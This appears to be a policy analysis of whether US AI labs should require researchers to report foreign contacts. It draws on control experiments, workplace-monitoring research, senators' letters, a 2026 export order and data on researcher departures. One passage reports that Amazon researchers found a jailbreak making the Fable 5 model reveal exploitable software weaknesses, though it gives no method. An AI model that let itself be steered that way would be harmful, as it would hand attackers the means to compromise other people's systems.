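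The lowest minimum did the most harm, probably because it showed distrust while requiring little from the selfish workers. If that holds outside the laboratory, a light reporting rule with little security value could be worse for a company than a stricter rule that clearly protects something.

Workers reacted much less badly when the experimenters, rather than the employer, set the minimum. They seem to have objected more to the employer's decision to control them than to the limit itself. AI researchers might therefore resent a contact-reporting duty less if the law required it of every lab than if their own company chose it, though a legal duty would also make them worry more about where the reports go.

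### Weaker results in later experiments

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the size of the effect. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the version with the 10-point minimum and called their attempt unsuccessful. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2025), in *Hidden costs of control*, which first appeared in 2012, ran the low and medium versions four more times with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that some workers give less under control, but the loss was usually too small to cancel out what employers gained from the minimum. FORRT classes the outcome as mixed in its replication database entry, *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

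Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors also gave participants the original study's questionnaire, which asks how motivated people would feel in imaginary jobs with and without control. The answers were much like those in the original study, even though behavior in the game was different. People may therefore overstate how much control would put them off, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask researchers how they would react to a reporting rule.

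In later versions of the game, workers reacted less negatively to the minimum when it did not single out one worker, and when it protected something that already belonged to the employer. A lab could defend a contact-reporting duty on both grounds, since the duty would apply to all staff and protect the lab's own research. It would be hard to argue that a rule covering only contacts in China singles no one out.

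Participants in all these games stood to lose very little. A student could protest by giving a stranger fewer points, whereas a researcher who resigns over a reporting form gives up a salary and perhaps a visa. On the other hand, the students had no reason to fear that the employer would later use the minimum against them.

### Monitoring in real jobs

A larger body of research covers electronic monitoring, such as cameras, location tracking or software that records typing speed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 73 separate samples with 17,512 people in total. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, many of which were probably also in the first paper. Both papers give their results as correlations,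 which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship.

| Correlation with monitoring | 2020 analysis | 2022 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Overall performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Harmful behavior at work, such as loafing | not reported | 0.09 |
| Intention to quit | not reported | not reported |

The link between monitoring and stress is the most consistent result. A correlation of 0.19 means that a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no link. With the lower figure of 0.11, it would be about 56 percent. Only the 2022 analysis found a link with job satisfaction that was clearly different from zero. Neither analysis found a reliable effect on overall performance, although the 2020 analysis found a small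 improvement (0.11) in how well people carried out their core tasks.

It is less clear that monitoring causes the stress. Siegel and colleagues found no link in laboratory studies, but a correlation of 0.16 in workplaces. A few minutes of monitoring in a laboratory may be too short to upset anyone. But nearly all the workplace studies compared people under more and less monitoring without assigning them at random, and many took place in call centers, where the work is stressful for other reasons and easy to monitor because it is standardised. It is also unclear whether monitoring causes harmful behavior, since companies may monitor more closely where staff already misbehave.

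Individual studies sometimes find the opposite of what critics of monitoring expect. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China at two points in time and found that monitoring went with better performance, partly because monitored employees had more confidence in their abilities. This was true whether the monitoring was meant to develop employees or to prevent problems. The study had no comparison group from another country, so it can't show whether people used to more monitoring mind it less.

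### Would people turn down the job or leave it?

Neither large analysis covers intention to quit, so the evidence on hiring and retention comes from a handful of smaller studies.

Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a summary of research for employers, reports a 2017 recruiting experiment by Holt, Lang and Sutton. Prospective candidates who read about a company with heavy monitoring thought it less ethical and seemed less likely to accept an offer from it. Adding the usual justifications for monitoring to the description did not improve the company's image. Of these studies, this one is closest to the situation of a candidate who finds a contact-reporting clause in an offer letter, but its candidates were judging a description and had no real offer to lose.

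Ethical Systems describes a possible increase in turnover among current staff, which may result indirectly from lower job satisfaction or less confidence at work. If so, the effect on departures would probably be smaller than the already small effect on satisfaction, because many dissatisfied people stay in their jobs.

In one experiment from *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) measured intention to quit. They had 814 people imagine working in a call center where either software or a person would monitor and evaluate them. People in the software group felt they had less autonomy and reported stronger intentions to resist. The gap narrowed when the description presented the monitoring as a way to help workers improve. Every participant imagined being monitored, so the experiment can't show how many people monitoring itself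 would drive away. It does suggest that employees could react worse if a lab had an AI model judge their contact reports than if a person did.

### Purpose, openness and intrusion

How a company monitors seems to affect employees' attitudes more than whether it monitors. Ravid and colleagues sorted studies by the reason workers were given for the monitoring. Monitoring to judge performance or prevent losses was associated with worse attitudes toward work (−0.20), while monitoring for safety or record-keeping was associated with slightly better ones (0.05). Attitudes were worst on average when no purpose was stated (−0.27), but that figure and the one for safety or record-keeping each come from only three samples. Stress was about the same in all three groups.

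A company would presumably describe contact reporting as a safety measure. Staff would decide whether to believe this based on what happened to the first person who reported something awkward. If that person lost access to a project, colleagues could reasonably conclude that the reports were a way of judging them.

More invasive monitoring made people feel less fairly treated (−0.16) and less free in their work (−0.22). Monitoring counted as more invasive if it covered more activities, identified individuals rather than groups, or gave workers less control over it. Workers with more control over the monitoring thought it fairer (0.26), as did workers whose employers told them more about it (0.22). Workers who were told more were also more satisfied with their jobs (0.38, from four samples).

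By these standards, a contact-reporting duty is mild in some ways and harsh in others. Employees write the reports themselves, so they know exactly what the company learns, and nobody records them while they work. But the reports cover their private lives, and researchers have to disclose facts about a mother or a friend who never agreed to it. Unlike being filmed, reporting also requires employees to act, so they can break the rule by forgetting to report a friend. Monitoring research offers little evidence about the fear of such mistakes.

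There is only weak evidence that people mind questions about their private lives much more than a count of their keystrokes. Ravid's group found no significant difference in attitudes or stress between monitoring aimed at the person, such as cameras and location tracking, and monitoring aimed at the task. However, very few of the studies covered monitoring of private thoughts, feelings or personal messages, which is probably the kind most similar to reporting a friendship.

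### People who already feel suspected

The reaction of foreign-born staff matters more here than the average reaction of the workforce. Suppose a reporting rule lowered job satisfaction by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ from one another) among the 20 percent of staff with the most foreign ties, and did not affect anyone else. The company average would fall by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily go undetected in a company-wide staff survey. That drop is about half the size of the already small effect in the 2022 analysis.

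Researchers have had people play the control game within and between groups. In both cases, control led some workers to put in less effort, but for different reasons. Workers whose employer belonged to their own group did not expect control and reacted badly to it. Workers whose employer belonged to the other group expected more control, but saw the same act of control as more hostile. Foreign-born researchers could react in either way. Someone who has spent ten years at a lab and feels part of it may be hurt to be asked about their contacts, while someone who already feels like an outsider may take the reporting form as confirmation that they are one.

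Membership in a laboratory group is a weak stand-in for being a Chinese scientist in America, because it carries no risk of jail. The survey that compared Chinese and other scientists' fear of government surveillance gives a better idea of how much the two groups already differ, but it did not test how either would respond to the same new rule. No published experiment seems to have given an identical disclosure duty to members of a suspected nationality and to their colleagues. Ravid and colleagues list how national culture affects reactions to monitoring as a question for future research.

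### Insider-risk programs that rely on support

Some security specialists also worry that control can backfire. The Software Engineering Institute (2016), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University that studies insider threats, has developed an approach it calls positive deterrence. Organizations usually rely on rules, technical restrictions and monitoring to force employees to act in the organization's interest. Positive deterrence is meant to complement these measures by making employees want to act that way. According to *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, one way to do this is to strengthen employees' belief that the organization values and supports them, which can increase their commitment and trust.

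*Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* argues that employees are less likely to harm an organization if they are absorbed in their work, feel supported and have close ties to their colleagues. Relying too much on force can weaken these bonds and create the disgruntled insiders it was supposed to stop. A contact-reporting duty could have this effect if it isolated foreign-born researchers from their colleagues.

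That model rests on thin evidence from three insider incidents and an exploratory survey of organizations. After a serious incident, managers may well remember the culprit as unhappy and badly treated, and three cases are too few to tell whether better support would have prevented anything. No one seems to have published a comparison of staff trust or turnover before and after a company introduced such a program. The model is also mainly about people who turn against their employer, whereas relationship reporting is mostly about loyal people whom a foreign state might threaten.

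### The argument that a clear rule reassures

Supporters of contact reporting can argue that a clear rule would be better for staff than no rule. Labs already worry about spies, and a researcher from China probably knows it. Without a rule, they have to guess whether the security team would object to dinner with a visiting professor from Beijing. A clear rule would let them check what is required, file a report if necessary and go to the dinner without worrying. If the company later asked about the professor, they could point to the report.

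The argument is stronger for people under pressure. Suppose a security officer in China visits a researcher's brother and suggests that the researcher send home information about their work. A researcher who has never discussed family with the company might fear that admitting to this would end their career, and keep quiet. If the company already knew about the brother and had promised in writing that people who report pressure keep their jobs, the researcher could go to the company for help.

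*Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, a review of the research, found that monitoring reduced trust in most studies. But it also cites research in which trust may have increased when employers explained the monitoring and its purpose in advance, and it suggests that poor communication may do more damage than the technology. The Energy Department's experience is consistent with this, since confusion about who counted as foreign made its staff more anxious.

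However, the studies of openness mostly compare well-explained monitoring with badly explained monitoring. They are good evidence that a lab with a contact-reporting duty should explain it carefully, but not that a lab without one would gain trust by introducing it. Explanations also may not help with recruiting, since in the recruiting experiment they did not improve the company's image among people who had yet to join. Unlike staff, candidates cannot check an employer's promises against how it treats their colleagues.

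A clear rule doesn't help much if people dislike what it requires. A list of reportable countries with only China on it, for example, would be easy to follow but could still put off Chinese researchers. A clear account of how the company handles reports and honest mistakes might reassure them. A lab could test this with little effort by showing its staff different versions of the rule before adopting one.

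## US government pressure over foreign staff at AI labs in 2026

In June 2026, a US export order barred all foreign nationals, including those working at Anthropic, from using two of the company's most advanced models. The Commerce Department withdrew the order after 18 days. Although the order did not involve contact reporting, it gave supporters of a reporting duty a new argument, that foreign-born researchers could be better off answering questions about their contacts if the government might otherwise exclude people by nationality.

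The argument is reasonable for researchers who are not US citizens. It is much weaker for naturalized citizens, because a ban on foreign nationals would not affect them. No event in 2026 shows that better vetting would have prevented the June order.

### The senators' questions

On 29 April 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. The standard text of the letter is in the Office of Senator Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The senators asked how many Chinese nationals each company had on staff, how many of them had privileged access to model weights or closely related assets, and how that number had changed. They also asked which roles, if any, each company considered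 too sensitive for a Chinese national to hold.

That last question may have put some pressure on the companies, because a company with no such roles would have to admit it to two senators worried about Chinese espionage, one of whom chaired the Judiciary Committee. But the senators did not tell any company to close roles or to make staff report their contacts, and they asked what government help would be useful.

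The nine companies had until 26 May to answer the April questions, though Axios gave the deadline as 20 May. None seems to have published a reply. In August, Banks wrote to the Treasury secretary about the risks of unreleased models, including theft by China, but did not mention the April questions or foreign staff (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

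The senators' most serious concern was coercion. Citing an April 2025 report, they wrote that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of national policy. They added that the Chinese Communist Party pressures and intimidates Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI, and that those with family or financial ties to mainland China are especially vulnerable. If the senators are right, the researchers with the most to fear from a contact-reporting duty are also the most likely to face the coercion it is meant to address. A lab that ignored this threat would leave those researchers without its help.

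However, counting Chinese nationals is a poor way to find the people at risk, because naturalised citizens often have parents in China. A Chinese citizen whose close relatives have all moved to California is probably safer than a naturalised citizen with parents in China, although Beijing has some extra power over its own citizens, for example when they renew a passport. By the senators' own reasoning, a company would learn more by asking about family and financial ties than by checking passports.

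The one theft the senators described involved no reported coercion. Earlier in 2026, a jury convicted a Chinese national who had worked at Google of stealing information about the company's AI development. The senators wrote that Chinese policies to encourage the country's AI industry had motivated him. They also cited an indictment that described Chinese programs offering salaries, research funds and laboratory space to researchers who bring knowledge home. Requiring researchers to report outside job offers would suit such a case better than requiring them to list their relatives, though a determined thief would probably ignore both rules. The threat of pressure through families is credible, but the senators gave no figure for how many AI researchers have faced it, and nobody outside government can say how common it is.

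### A proposed ban and an offer of help

Just Security cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that administration officials had already floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order on AI. No draft seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the ban would have covered staff from every country or only a few.

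*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed about a week before the Anthropic order, took a gentler approach. It gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI technology. Under these partnerships, the government could share intelligence about threats, help secure data centers, run joint exercises in which experts try to break AI systems, and help with "personnel vetting".

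The memorandum does not specify whom the government would vet, what criteria it would use, or who would keep the results. The 120 days ended in early October. The offer was voluntary for companies and did not require any employee to report a contact.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for wider release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company quoted in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted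 in The Irish Times.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers about a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The technique could make Fable 5 reveal software weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. Press accounts do not link the order to anything a foreign employee had done. Helen Toner, who runs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the Financial Times that export control was very poorly suited to the government's aim.

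Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users. Its other models stayed available, so foreign staff could still do some of their work. It is unclear whether American employees could still use the two models internally. This probably mattered to their foreign colleagues, because losing access is less insulting when everyone loses it.

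On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely, according to a 3 August letter from Adam Schiff and four other Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed that companies no longer needed a license to show either model to foreign nationals in the United States. But the decision covered only those two models, as Just Security points out, so the department could issue a similar order for the next one.

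### How the deemed-export rule works

The order could apply to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

Under US export rules, an employer that lets a Chinese citizen in San Francisco open a file of controlled engineering data has exported that file to China. If sending the file to Beijing would require a license, the employer needs one before the employee opens it. The employer might not need a license for a Canadian colleague to open the same file, because the restrictions vary by country. It would not need one for a US citizen born in China, and the rules generally treat green-card holders like citizens.

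Each license application covers one person and includes a resume, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will reach someone who shouldn't have it. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Exceptions let companies share some technology with nationals of partner countries without a license, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

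The June order was much broader than this. It restricted entire AI models and required a license for people from every country, so it shut out British researchers as well as Chinese ones. Published accounts refer to "foreign nationals" or "foreign persons", so it is unclear whether employees with green cards lost access.

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says officials most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets them privately inform a company that it needs a license. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A company can therefore learn overnight that some of its staff are no longer allowed to use a product they helped build.

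The rule can also affect foreign staff when the government has placed no controls on a model. An employee might test whether an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the model's answer might count as controlled information. Companies in other industries handle such risks with a technology control plan, which is a set of written procedures for deciding who may see what. Under such a plan, an AI lab would have to log employees' prompts and the model's answers, because the model can produce controlled information that was not in any existing file.

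The separate rules for military technology are stricter. Officials have a standing policy of refusing licenses for Chinese nationals, so a lab might have to keep them off some weapons-related tests, though most of a lab's staff would never do such work.

### Fear, and the lack of evidence about departures

The order caused considerable alarm. NDTV, drawing on a New York Times report, describes nearly a week of confusion at Anthropic as managers changed their explanation several times. Employees asked each other what to tell customers and what to believe. One asked when it would start to feel as though officials did not want the company to exist. None of the quoted messages is about nationality, visas or leaving.

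Concern also spread to other labs. *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (The State of AI, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on a message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff that weekend. Kwon said OpenAI had strongly argued to officials that keeping a lead in AI requires recruiting top talent from every country. The company was still trying to work out what the order meant for the rest of the industry.

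Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to convince many Chinese-born researchers at labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Other commentators thought tough controls could push researchers toward Europe. These forecasts date from the first few days, and none of these accounts names anyone who resigned or turned down an offer because of the order.

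Some researchers may have resigned over the order without it being reported. People rarely change jobs within 18 days, and those who do may not give reporters their reasons. In the earlier example of a lab with 300 foreign-born researchers, about 30 leave in a normal year, or one or two every 18 days. Even if the order had doubled that rate, nobody outside the company would have noticed one or two extra resignations.

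Anthropic could learn more by using its own records to compare how often foreign nationals and Americans left or declined job offers in the six months after the order. Both groups experienced the same confusion and worries about the company's future, but the order named only foreign nationals. If foreign nationals left or declined offers more often than before, relative to Americans, the order would be a likely reason.

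Even a clear effect of the order would be weak evidence about contact reporting. The order took away people's tools, whereas a reporting duty requires them to give information and normally lets them keep working. The order also came from the government, so staff could blame officials and feel that their employer was on their side. Researchers might be angrier with an employer that chose to ask about their families, or they might barely mind filling in a form after losing access to a model.

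### Would questions about contacts prevent a ban?

Just Security makes the fullest case for vetting people individually, with more checks for those who have more access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of official lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and be vetted continuously. What people could work on would then depend on their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality.

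This protects foreign-born staff only if a ban is a real possibility and vetting makes it less likely. A ban seems possible, since officials considered one for the whole industry and then imposed one on two models. But a permanent ban on all foreign nationals would badly damage the industry. Albergotti (2026) warned in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that applying the June restrictions to every lab might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them. A narrower ban on Chinese nationals would do less damage and is probably the more credible threat.

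The benefit of vetting is harder to show. Amazon's researchers would have found the same weakness in Fable 5 no matter how carefully Anthropic had vetted its staff. The order ended after two weeks of negotiation, and the earlier proposal failed because companies objected. There is no public evidence that a lab's knowledge of its employees' contacts made a difference in either case.

Vetting might matter more after a spying case. If an employee from one country stole a model's weights, officials might demand that the lab remove everyone else from that country. The lab could better defend keeping those employees if it had already reviewed them individually.

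But vetting researchers by their contacts can amount to a ban by nationality. The arms-export provision that Just Security recommends as a model lists continuing contact with a country's nationals as one sign of risk. A researcher from Beijing who calls home every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. If reviewers treat that as a reason to refuse access, nearly everyone from China will fail. The review is fairer than a ban only if reviewers expect such calls and look for something more worrying, such as secret payments or regular meetings with officials.

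Chinese nationals would also still need licenses for controlled technology, even after vetting. Careful access rules could limit the licenses to a few roles. Even so, vetting would protect Chinese nationals, the people most likely to face a ban, less fully than it would protect Canadians or Britons.

Some critics of the June order appear to accept some individual screening of foreign employees. Schiff and the other Democratic senators asked the administration how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees "who are determined not to present a national security risk", a determination somebody would have to make about each person. They also asked whether officials meant to use export controls again on foreign nationals inside the United States, and requested answers within 30 days.

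The groups that would benefit from avoiding a ban are not the same as those that would have to file reports. The table uses the earlier hypothetical research team of 100 and assumes that none of its 41 foreign nationals has a green card.

| Group (illustrative) | People | Ban on all foreign nationals | Duty to report foreign relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizens | 23 | Lose access | Many reports |
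| Other foreign nationals | 18 | Lose access | Many reports |
| US citizens born abroad | 24 | Keep access | Many reports for most |
| US citizens born in the US | 35 | Keep access | Few reports for most |

If contact reporting did prevent a ban, 41 people would keep their access in return for some paperwork and a loss of privacy, which might be a good deal for them. The 24 foreign-born citizens would lose the same privacy even though the ban would never have applied to them. If the ban would have covered only Chinese nationals, only 23 people would benefit, but all the others would still have to report.

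### Who could use the reports

The objection that contact reports would give the government a list to act on is weaker than it sounds for foreign nationals, because the June order excluded all of them without officials needing to know a single employee's name, let alone the names of that employee's parents. Employers already have to know who needs a visa. The order may also lead companies to record more people's nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check nationality.

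The objection is much stronger for naturalised citizens. Export rules based on nationality do not distinguish them from other Americans, but officials could use a file of their relatives to single them out. A future official who wanted to keep people with family in China away from frontier models could not easily identify the citizens among them unless their employers had already collected the information. The China Initiative gave researchers good reason to worry about this, because prosecutors used old disclosure forms as evidence.

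Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information to itself and give labs only recommendations about who should have access. This is partly a response to a California law on background checks. The law requires employers that use an outside firm for certain investigations to tell the person what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

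The employer would then know less about its employees' private lives, which some of them might welcome, but the government would hold the list that critics fear. An employee could also lose access on an agency's advice without learning which contact had caused concern. If the agency had confused the employee's cousin with someone of the same name, the employee might never get the chance to correct the mistake. A right to appeal to someone who could see the whole file would reduce this problem, but the government would still hold the list.

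A lab could instead ask for contact information only from foreign nationals who needed access to controlled work. They have the most to gain from individual vetting, and naturalised citizens would not have to report their contacts. But foreign governments can also pressure citizens with family abroad, so this approach would ignore much of the senators' concern about coercion. To address that concern, a lab would have to ask citizens as well, and it could not truthfully tell them that the questions protect them from a ban.

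### What the White House had agreed by December

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes a Semafor report. The accord is not binding, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

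By 31 December, each company is supposed to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set January dates for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

It is unclear whether the January standards will cover personnel. The published summaries focus on models and do not mention vetting, foreign staff or contact reporting. CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), for example, describes a plan for technical safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. But a company could reasonably take "internal controls" to include rules about which employees may use a model or copy its weights.

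The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National Intelligence. His office is responsible for Directive 3, the government's own contact-reporting rule. If the task force decided to add personnel rules, it could easily start from that one.

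## Which researchers have left, and where they went

No published account names a researcher who left a US AI lab because of a contact-reporting duty. Records of people who left for other reasons give some idea of where such a researcher might go. Most people who leave a frontier lab seem to join another American company. Few researchers from China have gone back, but those who have include the founder of one of China's leading AI companies.

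### A hundred researchers, six years later

The best count of departures comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, who followed up on the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 conference sample. In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten were at Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

On average, a little over 2 percent of the group left US institutions each year, a low rate for a period that included the China Initiative, long visa delays and the pandemic. Some Chinese engineers and researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that US customs officers had searched their electronic devices or those of friends and colleagues. Questions on a company form about friends abroad are mild by comparison, so few settled researchers seem likely to leave the country over the form alone.

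The count is less informative about departures from a particular employer, because researchers who moved from one American company to another count as having stayed, even though the first company lost them. It also covers few people at companies. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for US companies by 2025, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of the 41 worked for one of seven large technology companies, a group that includes Google and Meta but also Apple and Tesla. Probably no more than a couple of dozen worked at frontier labs.

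With a sample of 100 people, chance could easily move the result by six or seven points either way. Sheehan and Zhuang also had no comparison group, such as 100 Indian or American researchers from the same conference, so readers can't tell whether 13 departures in six years is unusual.

Ten departures to China can still matter a great deal, because some researchers have far more influence than others, while the retention rate gives all 100 equal weight. Two of the ten founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned an undergraduate degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where Yang was lead author of several widely cited papers. In 2023 Yang founded Moonshot AI in China. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups now build on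 its Kimi models.

The most famous case is a poor basis for judging the whole exchange, because the 87 who stayed in the United States may include people who did as much for American companies. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups' work. But two of the ten people who went to China founded companies there, compared with three of the 87 who stayed. These numbers are tiny, though they fit the idea that people go back when they get the chance to run something. If so, a contact-reporting duty would matter most to a researcher who already had an offer like that and was undecided.

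### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Stanford researchers Zegart and Johnston (2025) started with a successful Chinese lab and traced where its staff had come from. They collected the names on DeepSeek's first five papers, looked them up in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and reconstructed each person's career from the institutions listed on their publications. Their June 2026 update, published by the Hoover Institution (2026), added DeepSeek's next two papers.

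| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known career history | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Most of the 80 authors with US experience are now in China. They are the most cited group in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations each. In the update, most of the 13 authors who had spent five years or more in the United States had also gone back. Zegart and Johnston conclude that America has a retention problem because its institutions train researchers who then leave.

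A study of a Chinese lab's staff can't show what share of US-trained Chinese researchers return to China, because it will mostly find those who did. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States and 900 stay. Of the 100 who return, 40 join one lab, and five of the 900 who stayed also appear on its papers. Someone who studied only that lab's authors would find 45 people with American experience, 40 of them in China, and might report that 89 percent had returned, when the true figure is 10 percent.

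The lab's figure would also barely change if twice as many people left the United States. If 200 of the 1,000 went back instead of 100, and the lab hired the same proportion of them, it would have 80 returnees, but their share of its US-trained authors would rise only from 89 to about 94 percent. A study like this could therefore miss even a large effect of a contact-reporting duty. To measure departures, researchers have to start with people in the United States and track them over time, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

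The career histories may contain errors. The list of American institutions in the 2025 study includes Pfizer, Amgen, a cancer center in Houston and Boston Children's Hospital. A few AI engineers may have worked at such places, but OpenAlex has probably also confused some of DeepSeek's authors with other scientists of the same name. Fifteen authors had a US institution as their latest affiliation, which is odd for people who had just worked on a Chinese company's papers, though some may have moved afterwards. Of the 49 people with American experience, 31 had only one year of it, which could reflect a student exchange or a single paper by someone else.

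These errors would mostly exaggerate the authors' foreign experience, so the finding that DeepSeek relies on people trained in China probably holds. The Economist also found no foreign degrees among the core contributors to DeepSeek R1. At least half of the authors with known histories had never been at an American institution, so no rule at a US lab could have driven them away.

### Two researchers named Yao Shunyu

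Yao Shunyu, a physicist who moved into AI, is the clearest public case of a researcher leaving a US lab partly over its attitude to China. Yao joined Anthropic on 1 October 2024, resigned on 19 September 2025, and started at Google DeepMind ten days later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40 percent of the decision to strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements" and the rest to internal company matters that Yao could not disclose.

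Yao objected mainly to a recent announcement calling China an adversarial nation. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published 15 days before the resignation, uses the phrase "adversarial nations like China". That notice covered which companies could buy Anthropic's services and did not require employees to report or give up anything. Yao believed that most people at the company would disagree with the wording, but still saw no way to stay.

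This is some evidence that a reporting rule could drive researchers away by insulting them. If one phrase in a sales notice could help push a researcher out, a rule that singled out contacts in China might too, since it would apply to employees personally. But a company's public statements show what it stands for, and a researcher who stays may feel implicated in them. An internal form that covers every country might not provoke the same reaction.

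The 40 percent describes how much the statements weighed in Yao's decision, not the chance that Yao would have stayed without them. The undisclosed reasons alone might have been enough to make Yao leave. Yao also wanted experience of a second lab. The new job began so soon after the resignation that talks with Google may have started before the notice appeared.

Yao, who had worked on Anthropic's Claude models, left to join Google's Gemini team. Google is a direct competitor of Anthropic with large operations in the United States, and China gained nothing from the move.

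According to Tech Buzz China's (2026) profile of the physicist Yao Shunyu, another prominent AI researcher with the same name studied at Tsinghua at the same time. This other Yao (姚顺雨 in Chinese) left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. Awesome Capital's *China may move toward US path on AI* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, quotes him as wanting to build a long-term organization in China to develop AI with human-level abilities or better. The article does not say that anything at OpenAI prompted the move. Confusing the two researchers would give the false impression that Anthropic's hostility to China drove one of its researchers to a Chinese rival.

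Anthropic kept its position after the physicist left. In May 2026 it published a paper urging Washington to keep China as far out of the AI race as possible, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* (2026). Other Chinese-origin staff may have quietly left over such statements, and candidates may have turned down offers, but Anthropic has published no figures on either.

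### Ordinary movement between labs

AI researchers change employers so often that a few departures after a new rule would be weak evidence that the rule caused them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the best public data, which come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2025 Meta hired three such people for every one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22. Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about two in the summer of 2026.

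These ratios depend on how fast a lab is hiring, so they don't reliably show how many of its people leave. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's research and engineering staff had grown by about 97 percent a year and Anthropic's by 152 percent. If OpenAI starts a year with 100 people, ends it with 197 and hires 5.7 for each one who leaves, about 21 leave during the year. The same calculation for Anthropic gives about seven. The growth rates are averages over several years while the ratios are for 2025 alone, so these estimates could be well off. Still, the 10 percent used in the earlier example of a lab with 300 foreign-born researchers looks reasonable.

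None of these figures are broken down by nationality or birthplace. Anthropic's high ratio shows that its statements about China did not stop it from growing very fast, but it could have done so while losing an unusually large number of Chinese-origin researchers.

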